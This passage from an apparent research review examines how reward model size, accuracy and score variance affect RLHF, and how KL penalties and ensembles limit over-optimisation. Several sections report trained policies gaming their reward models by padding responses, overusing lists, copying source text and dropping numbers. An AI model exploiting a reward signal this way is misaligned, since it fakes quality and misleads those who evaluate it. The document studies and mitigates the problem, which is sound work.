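In several of these runs, the better reward model was several times as large as the policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tested the effect of judge size by holding the policy at 4 billion parameters and training it by online DPO with generative judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The gold judge was trained on votes on Reddit stories, and the smaller judges were trained on the gold judge's outputs. Each policy was trained for about 460 steps, and its quality was checked every 10 steps.

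With judges that gave only a verdict, the average gold Elo rating of the five best checkpoints followed the same pattern as the peak ratings, rising from 1,467 with a 4-billion-parameter judge to 1,513 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,630 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. With judges that reasoned first, the average fell from 1,488 at 8 billion parameters to 1,437 at 14 billion.

The researchers fitted a formula to all 16 combinations of policy size, judge size and judge type. For judges that gave only a verdict, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 Elo points, and doubling the policy's size with a gain of 176. The fit smooths over a lot of variation, since the actual step from 4 to 8 billion parameters added only 46 points. The researchers trained each combination only once.

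A developer with room for 12 billion parameters could give more of them to the policy or to the judge. With verdict-only judges, an 8-billion policy and a 4-billion judge scored 1,645, compared with 1,513 for a 4-billion policy and an 8-billion judge. With judges that reasoned first, the larger policy scored 1,402 and the smaller one 1,488. These comparisons leave out the compute needed after training, when only the policy is still used. A larger policy needs more compute for each use, so a developer who expects heavy use may prefer the smaller policy and larger judge even where the other division gives better stories.

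*ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller benefit from size in long-form writing. It used GRPO with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters as judges, without first training them on preferences. The test, WritingBench, has 1,000 writing tasks and a separate critic model that scores the results out of 100. In one version of the experiment the judge rated each text's overall quality, and in the other it checked the text against a list of requirements specific to the request.

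| Policy | Judge's task | 4B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, starting at 44.6 | Rate overall quality | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| 1.5B, starting at 44.6 | Check a list of requirements | 71.3 | 75.7 |
| 4B, starting at 72.4 | Rate overall quality | 78.2 | 79.7 |
| 4B, starting at 72.4 | Check a list of requirements | 81.8 | 82.6 |

The larger judge did better in all four comparisons, but giving the judge a checklist made a bigger difference. A 4-billion-parameter judge with a checklist beat an 8-billion-parameter judge without one by 10 points for the smaller policy and 2 points for the larger. The checklist made judging easier because a 235-billion-parameter model had already identified what each request called for. That takes one pass over the prompts before training, whereas a larger judge takes extra compute for every response. Half of the reward in the checklist version also came from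 meeting a target word count, so the checklist does not account for the whole gain.

An even smaller evaluator can work if it has a good answer to compare with. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) rewarded a policy for responses close in meaning to a human-written answer, as measured by text-embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. One embedding model had 33 million parameters and the other had 8 billion. With the small one, a 7-billion-parameter policy beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning on 14 of 18 benchmarks with each of two datasets. A 32-billion-parameter policy beat it on only 13 benchmarks with one dataset and 9 with the other, but the large embedding model raised these counts to 15 and 12.

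The researchers attribute the weaker results at 32 billion parameters to the small model's limited capacity. But the small model also processed only the first 512 tokens of each response, while the large model processed all of it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Neither model is a reward model in the usual sense, because neither was trained on preferences and both needed a reference answer for every prompt.

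Hou and colleagues varied the size of the policy instead. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF raised the average score on three reasoning benchmarks by 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy but only 1.9 points for a 200-billion-parameter one. The gains also shrank as the policy grew when the reward model had 200 billion parameters, so the decline may not be due to the reward model being too small. A larger policy starts with better answers and has less room to improve, which could explain the decline whatever the size of the reward model. Gao and colleagues' larger policy also gained less, although it began to over-optimise at almost the same KL distance.

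### Why the results conflict

The results differ most on chat. On AlignBench, a benchmark of general assistance in Chinese, Hou and colleagues' policy did clearly better with the 9-billion-parameter reward model than with the 32-billion-parameter one. Wang and colleagues found the opposite on Arena-Hard, where the largest reward model gave the best result after they corrected for style. Ivison and colleagues' results fall in between. On AlpacaEval 2, reward model size made almost no difference with one set of training data and a six-point difference with the other.

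Noise in the preference data may account for part of this. Hou and colleagues suggest that their larger reward model overfitted the noise in human preferences. This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that a 7-billion-parameter base model often lost more accuracy than smaller ones when they swapped some of the labels. Wang and colleagues left out the near-ties in HelpSteer3, where labels are least reliable, so their large reward model may have had less noise to overfit. Noise doesn't explain every result, since Ivison and colleagues' larger reward model gained most on AlpacaEval 2 with the data they thought noisier.

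Differences in how the benchmarks treat style could also affect the results. If AlignBench's judge gives higher scores to long or well-formatted answers, a policy trained with a small reward model that encourages them would score well there. The 7-billion-parameter reward model also looked better on Arena-Hard before style control than after it. Applying style control to Hou and colleagues' two policies would show whether the smaller reward model's advantage remains once style is accounted for.

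The results may also differ because the policies moved different distances from their starting points. Under Gao and colleagues' PPO formula, small and large reward models give similar results early in training and diverge later. Ivison and colleagues tuned the KL penalty and found small differences on most tests. Their 70-billion-parameter reward model was also less sensitive to the penalty's strength and still worked well when the penalty was weak. Wang and colleagues' standard recipe had no KL penalty, so the policy had more freedom to exploit the smallest reward model. A comparison with a strong penalty may therefore make a small reward model look safer than it would be in a longer or less restricted run.

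Ivison and colleagues also trained some policies for longer. AlpacaEval scores kept improving, while scores fell on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions such as word limits. Two developers with the same reward models could therefore disagree about which was better because they stopped training at different points or cared about different tests.

Wang and colleagues found that including mathematics prompts in RLHF lowered AIME accuracy by 2%, while Ivison and colleagues gained up to 16 points on GSM8K from such prompts. These results need not conflict, because AIME problems are far harder than those in GSM8K and Wang and colleagues' policy had already had extensive training in reasoning. A reward model that can help a weak policy with school mathematics may still be too unreliable to correct a strong one on competition problems.

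### What GRPO and online DPO can show about PPO

Both comparisons under PPO date from 2024, and later ones used other algorithms. Only Hou and colleagues ran both PPO and GRPO with the same policy and reward models. With four responses per prompt, the larger reward model improved the average by 1.6 points under GRPO and 1.2 under PPO. With 16 responses, the improvements were 0.8 and 0.6. The larger model's advantage was therefore similar under both algorithms, at least on these five benchmarks.

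However, GRPO moved the policy further from its starting point than PPO did and lengthened its responses much more. A small reward model that overrates long answers could therefore do more damage under GRPO than under PPO. Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter reward model might have caused less padding in a PPO run with a KL penalty, but a GRPO experiment cannot show how much less.

When PPO's value model starts as a copy of the reward model, a larger reward model may also improve the value model's predictions. GRPO has no value model, so a comparison under GRPO measures only the effect of better scores.

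Online DPO differs more from PPO because it uses only the judge's choice between two responses. Suppose a reward model overrates one response by 1 point and another by 10. If each error makes the wrong response win its comparison, online DPO treats them alike, whereas PPO generally pushes the policy harder towards the second response. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also had the judge compare each pair in both orders and discarded pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out. Under PPO, an ordinary reward model scores every response, however uncertain that score is. The benefit of a judge larger than the policy may well carry over to PPO, but these experiments did not test this.

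The table gives the main results. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Algorithm and policy | Reward model sizes | Reward model's training data | Test | Result, smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | PPO, 13B | 13B, 70B | UltraFeedback | 11 benchmarks | 62.2 → 62.8 |
| Ivison and colleagues | PPO, 13B | 13B, 70B | Six datasets | 11 benchmarks | 61.6 → 61.8 |
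| Ivison and colleagues | PPO, 8B | 8B, 70B | UltraFeedback | 11 benchmarks | 64.9 → 65.8 |
| Hou and colleagues | PPO, 9B | 9B, 32B | Chat preferences, correctness labels | 5 benchmarks | 52.3 → 53.5 |
| Hou and colleagues | PPO, 9B | 9B, 32B | Chat preferences, correctness labels | AlignBench | Smaller model better |
| Wang and colleagues | GRPO, 7B | 7B to 72B | 82,000 preference pairs | Arena-Hard with style control | 72B best |
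| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | Online DPO, 4B | 4B, 8B, 14B (verdict only) | Gold judge's verdicts on stories | Gold Elo | 1,467 → 1,513 → 1,630 |
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | Online DPO, 4B | 8B, 14B (reasoning first) | Gold judge's verdicts on stories | Gold Elo | 1,488 → 1,437 |
| Chen and colleagues | GRPO, 4B | 4B, 8B (with checklist) | No preference training | WritingBench | 81.8 → 82.6 |

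## Why higher accuracy does not guarantee a better reward signal

Ivison and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter reward model scored 12.6 points lower on RewardBench than their 70-billion-parameter one, but the policy trained with it using PPO was nearly as good. A developer who wants to save compute may instead have a very small reward model with a high test score.

### Small models with high scores

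*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) describes reward models of 150 and 400 million parameters built from ModernBERT, a language model that reads text in both directions and predicts hidden words. Each reward model reads a prompt and two candidate answers, then completes a sentence by filling in the number of the better answer. Pan trained separate specialist models for chat, reasoning and safety, and one 400-million-parameter model on all three kinds of data. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench, alongside that of a much larger model.

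| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 150 million | 73.5% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Specialists, 400 million | 78.8% | 91.2% | 89.3% | 86.4% |
| One model for everything, 400 million | 71.0% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| Llama3-SteerLM-RM, 70 billion | 89.7% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 91.0% |

The 400-million-parameter specialist slightly outscored a model 175 times its size on reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, but made about twice as many errors on chat. Pan suggests that the larger models do better on chat because their developers had already fine-tuned them on conversations. Fine-tuning the small model for one pass over conversational data raised its chat score to 83.9%.

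The comparison somewhat favours the small models because they receive both answers at once, whereas the official RewardBench procedure doesn't let a reward model compare them directly, a difference Pan acknowledges. The format also suits online DPO better than PPO, which needs a score for each response. The high scores also depend on specialisation. The same network did much worse when Pan trained it on everything, and averaging the specialists' weights didn't produce a good general model either. A developer with a varied set of prompts would have to send each prompt to the right specialist.

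Pan measured the models' accuracy on fixed pairs and did not use them to train a policy. Their accuracy may be weak evidence of how well they would work under PPO, for reasons that apply to reward models of any size.

### Accuracy on other models' responses

During PPO, a reward model scores only the current policy's responses, while a benchmark usually contains responses from other models. To measure the effect of this difference, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained five reward models from the same 2.8-billion-parameter starting model and varied only the source of the preference pairs. One learned only from UltraFeedback's responses, another only from the policy's own, and the other three from mixtures of the two. A separate gold reward model labelled all the pairs.

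The reward model trained on UltraFeedback's responses ordered 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy. The one trained on the policy's responses ordered 63.0% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66.0% of the policy's pairs correctly. A developer who tested both on UltraFeedback would have chosen the first, although it was the least accurate of the five on the policy's responses, which are what a reward model scores during PPO. The model trained on a mixture that used the policy's responses for three-quarters of the prompts was only 3 points less accurate than the first on UltraFeedback and about 7 points more accurate on the policy's responses.

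Even accuracy on the policy's own responses goes out of date as PPO changes the policy.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Two reward models with the same accuracy can push a policy in different directions. Suppose a test contains 100 pairs, the longer response is better in 50 of them, and two reward models are each 80% accurate. The first makes its 20 errors at random, ten on pairs where the longer response is better and ten on pairs where the shorter one is. It scores the longer response higher 50 times, so it puts no overall pressure on length. The second makes all 20 errors on pairs where the shorter response is better. It scores the longer response higher 70 times, so it pushes the policy towards longer responses.

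*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* includes a short derivation of the same point for online DPO. Let Δ be how much training has raised the better response's log-probability relative to the worse one's, compared with the reference model. The loss with the correct label is −ln σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model and β controls how strongly DPO holds the policy to the reference model. With the wrong label, the loss is −ln σ(−βΔ). Subtracting the gradient of the first from the gradient of the second gives

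β∇Δ

where ∇Δ is the change in the policy's weights that would widen the gap between the two responses fastest. A wrong label therefore shifts the update by an amount that depends on the pair. Errors on unrelated pairs shift the weights in scattered directions and partly cancel out. If all the errors favour the same feature, such as a dramatic opening line, the shifts add up. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation of their results and did not have the measurements to test it.

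Under PPO the size of each error matters too, but accuracy counts large and small errors equally.

### Correct rankings with almost no difference in score

A policy can also learn very slowly from a reward model that ranks every response correctly. Suppose a policy gives three possible responses equal probability, and two reward models rank them in the same order. If the first model's scores are widely spread and the second's are nearly equal, the policy will learn more slowly from the second.

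| | Wide scores | Narrow scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best, middle and worst response | 1, 0, −1 | 0.1, 0, −0.1 |
| Pairs in the correct order | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Variance of the scores | 0.67 | 0.0067 |
| Probability of the best response after one update | 44.8% | 34.5% |
| Scores divided by their standard deviation | 1.22, 0, −1.22 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |

In this example, the update changes each response's logit, the number the policy converts into a probability, by the response's probability times the difference between its score and the average. The best response's logit rises by 1/3 × 1 = 0.33 when the scores are far apart, but by only 0.033 when they are close together, which barely raises its probability from 33.3%.

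The difference in the last row depends on how the rewards are normalised. Dividing by the spread within each group of responses, as GRPO commonly does, makes the two reward models identical, but a single scaling factor for all prompts may not. Suppose the narrow model also gives −3 to answers in the wrong language, which the policy almost never writes. Its scores then look well spread on a broad test set, so a common factor barely changes them, and the policy still gets roughly 0.1, 0 and −0.1 for the answers it writes. Even dividing by the spread within each group doesn't remove every difference between reward models. Scores of 1, 0.9 and −1 put the responses in the same order, but give the policy little reason to prefer the best response to the second best.

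Razin and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses a given policy would write to a prompt. Let V be its average over the training prompts for the starting policy. The time until the expected reward has risen by a chosen amount is then at least

C × V^(−1/3)

where C depends on the size of the rise, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum response length and properties of the network. In the example, the narrow model's variance is a hundredth of the wide model's, so with C unchanged its minimum time is about 4.6 times as long. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as to the score that training optimises.

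Earlier work had shown that low reward variance makes the gradient small, but a small gradient could in principle grow quickly once the policy starts to change. The difficult part of Razin and colleagues' proof was showing that this can't happen when the variance is low.

The theorem gives only a minimum time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. It also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small updates, whereas PPO estimates its gradients from a sample of responses and clips its objective.

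A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, a reward model can rank all responses correctly and still take arbitrarily long to improve the gold reward, while another can get nearly all of its rankings wrong and improve it quickly. The inaccurate model does this by giving one good response a far higher score than all the others. Its mistakes about the other responses do little harm because the policy soon stops producing those responses.

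This result uses a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every possible response to every prompt. Real language models share their weights between responses, so reinforcing one response changes many others. The theorem also shows only that such reward models exist. At almost any accuracy, a policy learns quickly from some reward models and slowly from others, and the theory gives no reason to think that learning from accurate ones is usually slow.

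For best-of-n, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. Only the order of the scores affects which response is selected, so scores that are close together do no harm.

### Reward variance in training runs

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues optimised a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against each of their five reward models. They added a sixth by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order, and also trained directly on the gold reward. Before training, they put all the reward models on a common scale. They trained with RLOO, which, like GRPO, compares several responses to a prompt instead of using a value model.

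| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed gold model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, even the uncompressed gold model did worse than one of the proxies. In longer runs the ranking could change, because the gold reward levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell. Policies trained on accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward at a smaller KL distance. So reward variance mostly affected how quickly the policy improved, while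 accuracy mostly affected how much of the improvement was real.

After one epoch, the correlation between reward variance and the rise in gold reward was 0.83. Averaging variance with accuracy raised it to 0.94. Accuracy on UltraFeedback alone had a correlation of −0.51, but that figure is based on no more than seven reward models, one of which the researchers had built to be accurate and slow. They warn that the relationship can differ with a different selection of models.

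Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises their variance, but it also magnifies the noise in gradients estimated from a few responses, and it did not change the pattern in preliminary experiments. Training the reward model to leave larger gaps between good and bad responses may work better, though Razin and colleagues leave this open.

The five trained reward models were the same size, so their results don't directly show the effect of size. But they suggest that a small reward model trained partly on the policy's own responses could be more useful than its score on public preference pairs implies.

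### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues had already reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) that the most accurate reward model does not necessarily train the best policy. They used PPO to train three versions of T5, an older Google language model, with about 60, 220 and 770 million parameters. The policies wrote long answers to ambiguous factual questions from QA-Feedback, a dataset with 3,853 training questions. Separate experiments rewarded relevance, factuality and completeness.

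Chen and colleagues trained reward models of the same size, all based on Longformer, a network designed for long texts. They varied accuracy by stopping training at different points, from 2 steps to 5,730. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. In all three tasks and at all three policy sizes, moderately accurate reward models led to the best results.

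The researchers attribute this to overfitting in the most accurate reward models. Reward variance may also be part of the explanation. The reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable scores than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable scores for factuality.

The study's evaluation is weak because the three separate reward models that judged the finished policies had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, hardly better than the best reward models used for training. Such evaluators can easily score a quirk as an improvement. The study also covers only one dataset and very small policies and, by its own account, did not vary the reward model's size or architecture. It is reasonable evidence that the last few points of accuracy can fail to improve the policy, but not that developers should aim for moderate accuracy.

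### Judges that reason before answering

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found a similar reversal with much larger models. At every judge size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than answer-only judges did. But in online DPO, answer-only judges produced the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings, with an average lead of 126 Elo points across all eight. The exception was the smallest policy, a 0.6-billion-parameter model that peaked at 1,048 with a reasoning judge and 1,013 with an answer-only judge. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges.

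A more accurate checkpoint of the same judge can also give a worse reward signal. During training, the static accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge rose from 59.7% to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. The 250-step checkpoint trained a better policy than the 300-step one, so selecting the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy would have led to a worse policy.

One hypothesis is that the reasoning judges learned arguments that reach the right verdict on the training stories but fail on the policy's stories, because their training rewarded only the final verdict. The experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning, though, because the researchers trained the reasoning judges with GRPO and the answer-only judges with supervised fine-tuning.

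The ranking also depends on the gold judge, whose limits the researchers acknowledge. The judge was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. People wrote the stories in those pairs, so the judge could become unreliable on stories from a heavily trained policy. Like Gao and colleagues' gold model, it comes from the same family as the models trained on its labels, in this case Qwen3. It gives verdicts without reasoning, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges and favour the policies they trained.

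A small check with a different judge, a Qwen3 model of 235 billion parameters, gives this concern some support. It compared the best outputs from two pairs of 4-billion-parameter policies on 40 prompts each. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the gold ratings differed by 135 points, so on the usual Elo scale the answer-only policy should win about 69% of comparisons, but it won 17 of 40 (42.5%). With 14-billion-parameter judges, it should win about 82%, but it won 25 of 40 (62.5%). The combined 42 wins out of 80 are too close to half to show which policy was better. The reversal may therefore be smaller than the gold ratings suggest, or partly specific to the gold judge.

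### What benchmark scores predict

None of this makes accuracy irrelevant. In the same story-writing experiments, the researchers also tried judges that they had not trained on preferences. The reasoning version agreed with the gold judge on only about 60% of pairs. Its policy peaked at 542 Elo, compared with 803 for the trained reasoning judge, and the answer-only judges showed an even larger gap, 476 against 961. (The policy of the trained reasoning judge later declined so far that the two reasoning runs ended close together.)

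Razin and colleagues found the same with public reward models. Of the four they tried, the one with the lowest RewardBench score (65.4) had the highest reward variance for every starting policy, and the reward it assigned rose the most during training. Much of that rise was not real improvement, and the gold reward did not rise to match. Among the better reward models, the best choice depended on the starting policy.

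Benchmarks are much less useful for choosing between good reward models. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, took nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to choose preference pairs from the same responses by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They then trained a copy of that model on each set of pairs with DPO and put the trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers. Unlike most experiments on this question, this one used human judges, who cast 12,190 votes.

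RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated of the nine policies. That policy was rated six points below the starting model, a difference within the margin of error. Two reward models from one family, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, produced policies rated 1,209 and 1,216, respectively. In another family, the 7-billion-parameter reward model produced a policy rated 31 points higher than the 20-billion-parameter model did.

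Frick and colleagues got better predictions from accuracy on a large, varied set of human votes, and their benchmark's correlation with the final ratings reached 0.77. A reward model's weaker categories often predicted the outcome better than its average, perhaps because a policy can exploit any area in which the reward model is poor. Pan's specialists are strong on reasoning but weak on chat, so by this standard they would be a worrying choice for a policy that has to do both. However, the evidence comes from only nine reward models and from DPO on a fixed set of responses, whereas PPO gives the policy more opportunity to find the reward model's errors.

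*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested the link between reward model accuracy and PPO results. In this benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Most of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users. Existing models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. One category also checks the spread of the scores. For example, when the prompt is to name a colour of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both well above any wrong answer.

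The benchmark predicted best-of-16 performance well. Across 113 reward models, its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results on ordinary tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. For PPO, Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy, Tülu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised the policy's average from 54.1 to around 60, about what DPO achieved with the same preference data. Malik and colleagues reported only the best checkpoint for each reward model, which would hide any difference in how badly the policies declined later.

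Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than this plateau because they came from a different line of models than the policy. Even reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve the Tülu policy, although both descend from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 model, and weakening the KL penalty did not solve the problem. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own models rather than simply download that reward model.

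That advice is harder to follow with a small reward model, because a model much smaller than the policy cannot start from the policy's checkpoint. The nearest substitute is a smaller model from the same family that has gone through the same fine-tuning as the policy and is then trained on preference pairs for the prompts that PPO will use.

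## Ways to limit over-optimisation of a small reward model

A developer with a small reward model can stop the policy from moving far enough to exploit it, combine several small models, limit the influence of extreme scores, or retrain the reward model as the policy changes. These methods differ widely in cost. Only retraining on new labels gives the reward model information about the responses the policy now produces.

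### KL penalties and early stopping

The KL penalty charges the policy for every nat it moves, so training settles where a further gain in score no longer covers the charge. A rough calculation shows where that happens. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy reward eventually grew roughly in line with d, the square root of the KL distance. If it rises by s for each unit of d and the penalty coefficient is c, PPO maximises

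sd − cd²

which peaks at d = s/(2c). With s = 1, a coefficient of 0.05 stops the policy at d = 10, or 100 nats, and a coefficient of 0.2 stops it at about 6 nats. In the earlier illustrative example for PPO, the gold reward peaked at 20 nats with the smaller reward model and 106 nats with the larger one. Stopping exactly there would take coefficients of 0.11 and 0.05, so the smaller reward model needs a penalty more than twice as strong.

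The developer does not know where the peak is, because the proxy reward keeps rising after the policy has passed it. To find it, the developer needs a separate judge, human or automatic, to check the policy at intervals. The developer can then also stop training at the best checkpoint. Early stopping does not need a reference model, which accounts for about a fifth of the operations in the estimate for InstructGPT's PPO setup.

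Gao and colleagues compared several KL penalty strengths with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL distance, the gold reward was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, so it acted like early stopping. The penalty also raised the proxy reward at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two rewards. PPO apparently found ways to raise the proxy reward while moving less from the initial policy, but these did not improve quality.

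The researchers warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. They also could not explain why PPO's own limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty.

Later experiments broadly support the comparison with early stopping. With 25% of the labels reversed, Coste and colleagues needed a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation of a single reward model, and this considerably reduced the final gold reward. Single reward models achieved their best final result with a coefficient of 0.01, among those tried, even though it was too weak to prevent over-optimisation.

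*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) argues that a KL penalty does not correct the reward model's errors and keeps the policy close to the reference model even where moving away would bring a real improvement. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) also describes reduced exploration as a drawback of the penalty.

The best argument for using a penalty as well as early stopping is that it can stabilise training. Wang and colleagues found that adding a penalty was effective when RLHF collapsed early. Gao and colleagues' smooth curves would not show this benefit, because a collapsing run may never reach its peak.

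### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of several reward models that score the same response. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. They compared the plain average with two more cautious ways of combining the scores r₁ to r_k. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score:

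R = min(r₁, …, r_k)

Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

R = mean(r₁, …, r_k) − λ × variance(r₁, …, r_k)

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The table applies all three methods to invented scores from three members, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, overrated by one member | 3.0, 0.6, 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
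| Good | 1.2, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Poor, overrated by all members | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

For the first response, the squared distances from the mean are 2.89, 0.49 and 1.00. Their average is 1.46, and subtracting half of that from the mean of 1.30 leaves 0.57. The plain average ranks this poor response above the good one, while both cautious methods rank the good one higher. No method detects the error in the last row, because the members' scores agree.

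The members' scores must also share a zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves arbitrary. If one member's scores were all 5 points higher than the others', the worst-case method would almost never use them. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two responses' scores in each pair. The penalty pushes the two scores towards opposite values, such as 0.5 and −0.5.

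Coste and colleagues' main experiments used reward models of 44 million parameters. Under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples per prompt, ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single model when all labels were correct, and by about 75% when 25% of the labels were reversed. Neither cautious method over-optimised in either case, but the plain average did with the noisy labels.

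Over-optimisation was harder to control with PPO. Without a KL penalty, both cautious methods reduced it and ended with a higher gold reward than the alternatives, but the gold reward still fell from its peak. Adding a penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented this decline without a notable loss of performance, with or without label noise. A single reward model had needed a penalty 20 times as large under noisy labels.

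Disagreement among ensemble members during PPO helps explain the difference between the methods. With noisy labels, the variance of their rewards grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when PPO optimised the average, but to only about 1.2 times under uncertainty weighting. Optimising the average had let the policy drift towards responses that some members overrated. Four or five members were usually enough, though the fifth added little after a noticeable gain from the fourth.

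### Errors that the members share

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained T5 models from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the random seed. They fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, so they could compare ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run with ensembles whose members came from different runs.

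The reward models of the same size had almost the same static accuracy, but two models from different pretraining runs picked different best-of-16 responses more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue and at every size. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more often, including on responses that the other models rated poorly. Fine-tuning one pretrained model several times, as Coste and colleagues did, therefore reveals only some of the possible errors.

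On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with one 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy in 85.3% of comparisons on average. An ensemble whose members shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately raised it to 90%. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. Under PPO, a separate judge not trained on those preferences detected more over-optimisation than the larger reward model did.

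Even separate pretraining did not remove errors that all ensemble members had learned from the preference data or from similar pretraining text. In the dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After PPO against an ensemble with separate pretraining, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original posts. Training for factual accuracy instead produced shorter summaries that left out numbers, an easy way to avoid false statements.

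Ensembles are most useful for responses near the boundary between good and bad, where small differences in training change whether a model rates them good or bad. Far from the training data, all the models in an ensemble may wrongly extrapolate the same pattern, so they agree even though their scores are least reliable there. The last row of the table of invented scores shows an example.

### Five small reward models or one larger one

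An ensemble of small reward models does not necessarily need less memory or fewer operations than one large model. The earlier rules for memory and operations give these figures for five models with 7 billion parameters each and for one with 35 billion.

| | Five 7B models | One 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to score one token | 70 billion | 70 billion |
| Memory for frozen weights | 70 GB | 70 GB |
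| Memory to train on preference pairs | 112 GB, one model at a time | 560 GB |
| Memory for a value model of the same size as one reward model | 112 GB | 560 GB |
| Operations per token for that value model | 56 billion | 280 billion |

Scoring a response takes the same compute with five 7-billion-parameter reward models as with one of 35 billion parameters. The ensemble saves memory when the developer trains the reward models, and it saves both memory and compute during PPO if the value model starts as a copy of one member. Fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model also requires a pretrained model of that size, and Coste and colleagues point out that pretraining a larger model takes far more compute than fine-tuning several copies of an available one. This advantage disappears if each member needs its own pretraining, since pretraining five 7-billion-parameter models takes about as much compute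 as pretraining one of 35 billion on the same amount of text.

Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. did not design their comparisons to match compute. They mainly compared an ensemble of five models with a single model the size of one member, so the ensemble used five times as much compute for scoring. Their results show that five small models are better than one, but not whether they are better than one model five times as large.

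Coste and colleagues found that the benefits of ensembling and of larger reward models add up. Their cautious ensemble methods still improved results with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, which were almost as large as the policy. The choice between more ensemble members and a larger reward model matters mainly when the budget is too small for both.

*UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs from earlier research that use less compute or memory. One gives a single network several scoring layers, so an ensemble needs little more compute and memory than one model, but its members share nearly all their weights. Another trains small add-on matrices (LoRA adapters) for each member. This saves memory, and in one comparison it limited reward hacking better than separate scoring layers did, but each member still needs its own forward pass. A third averages the weights of several fine-tuned models into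 one, which removes the extra compute for scoring but also the disagreement between members that cautious methods rely on. Members built on the same pretrained network keep the weakness that Eisenstein and colleagues identified.

### Limiting extreme scores

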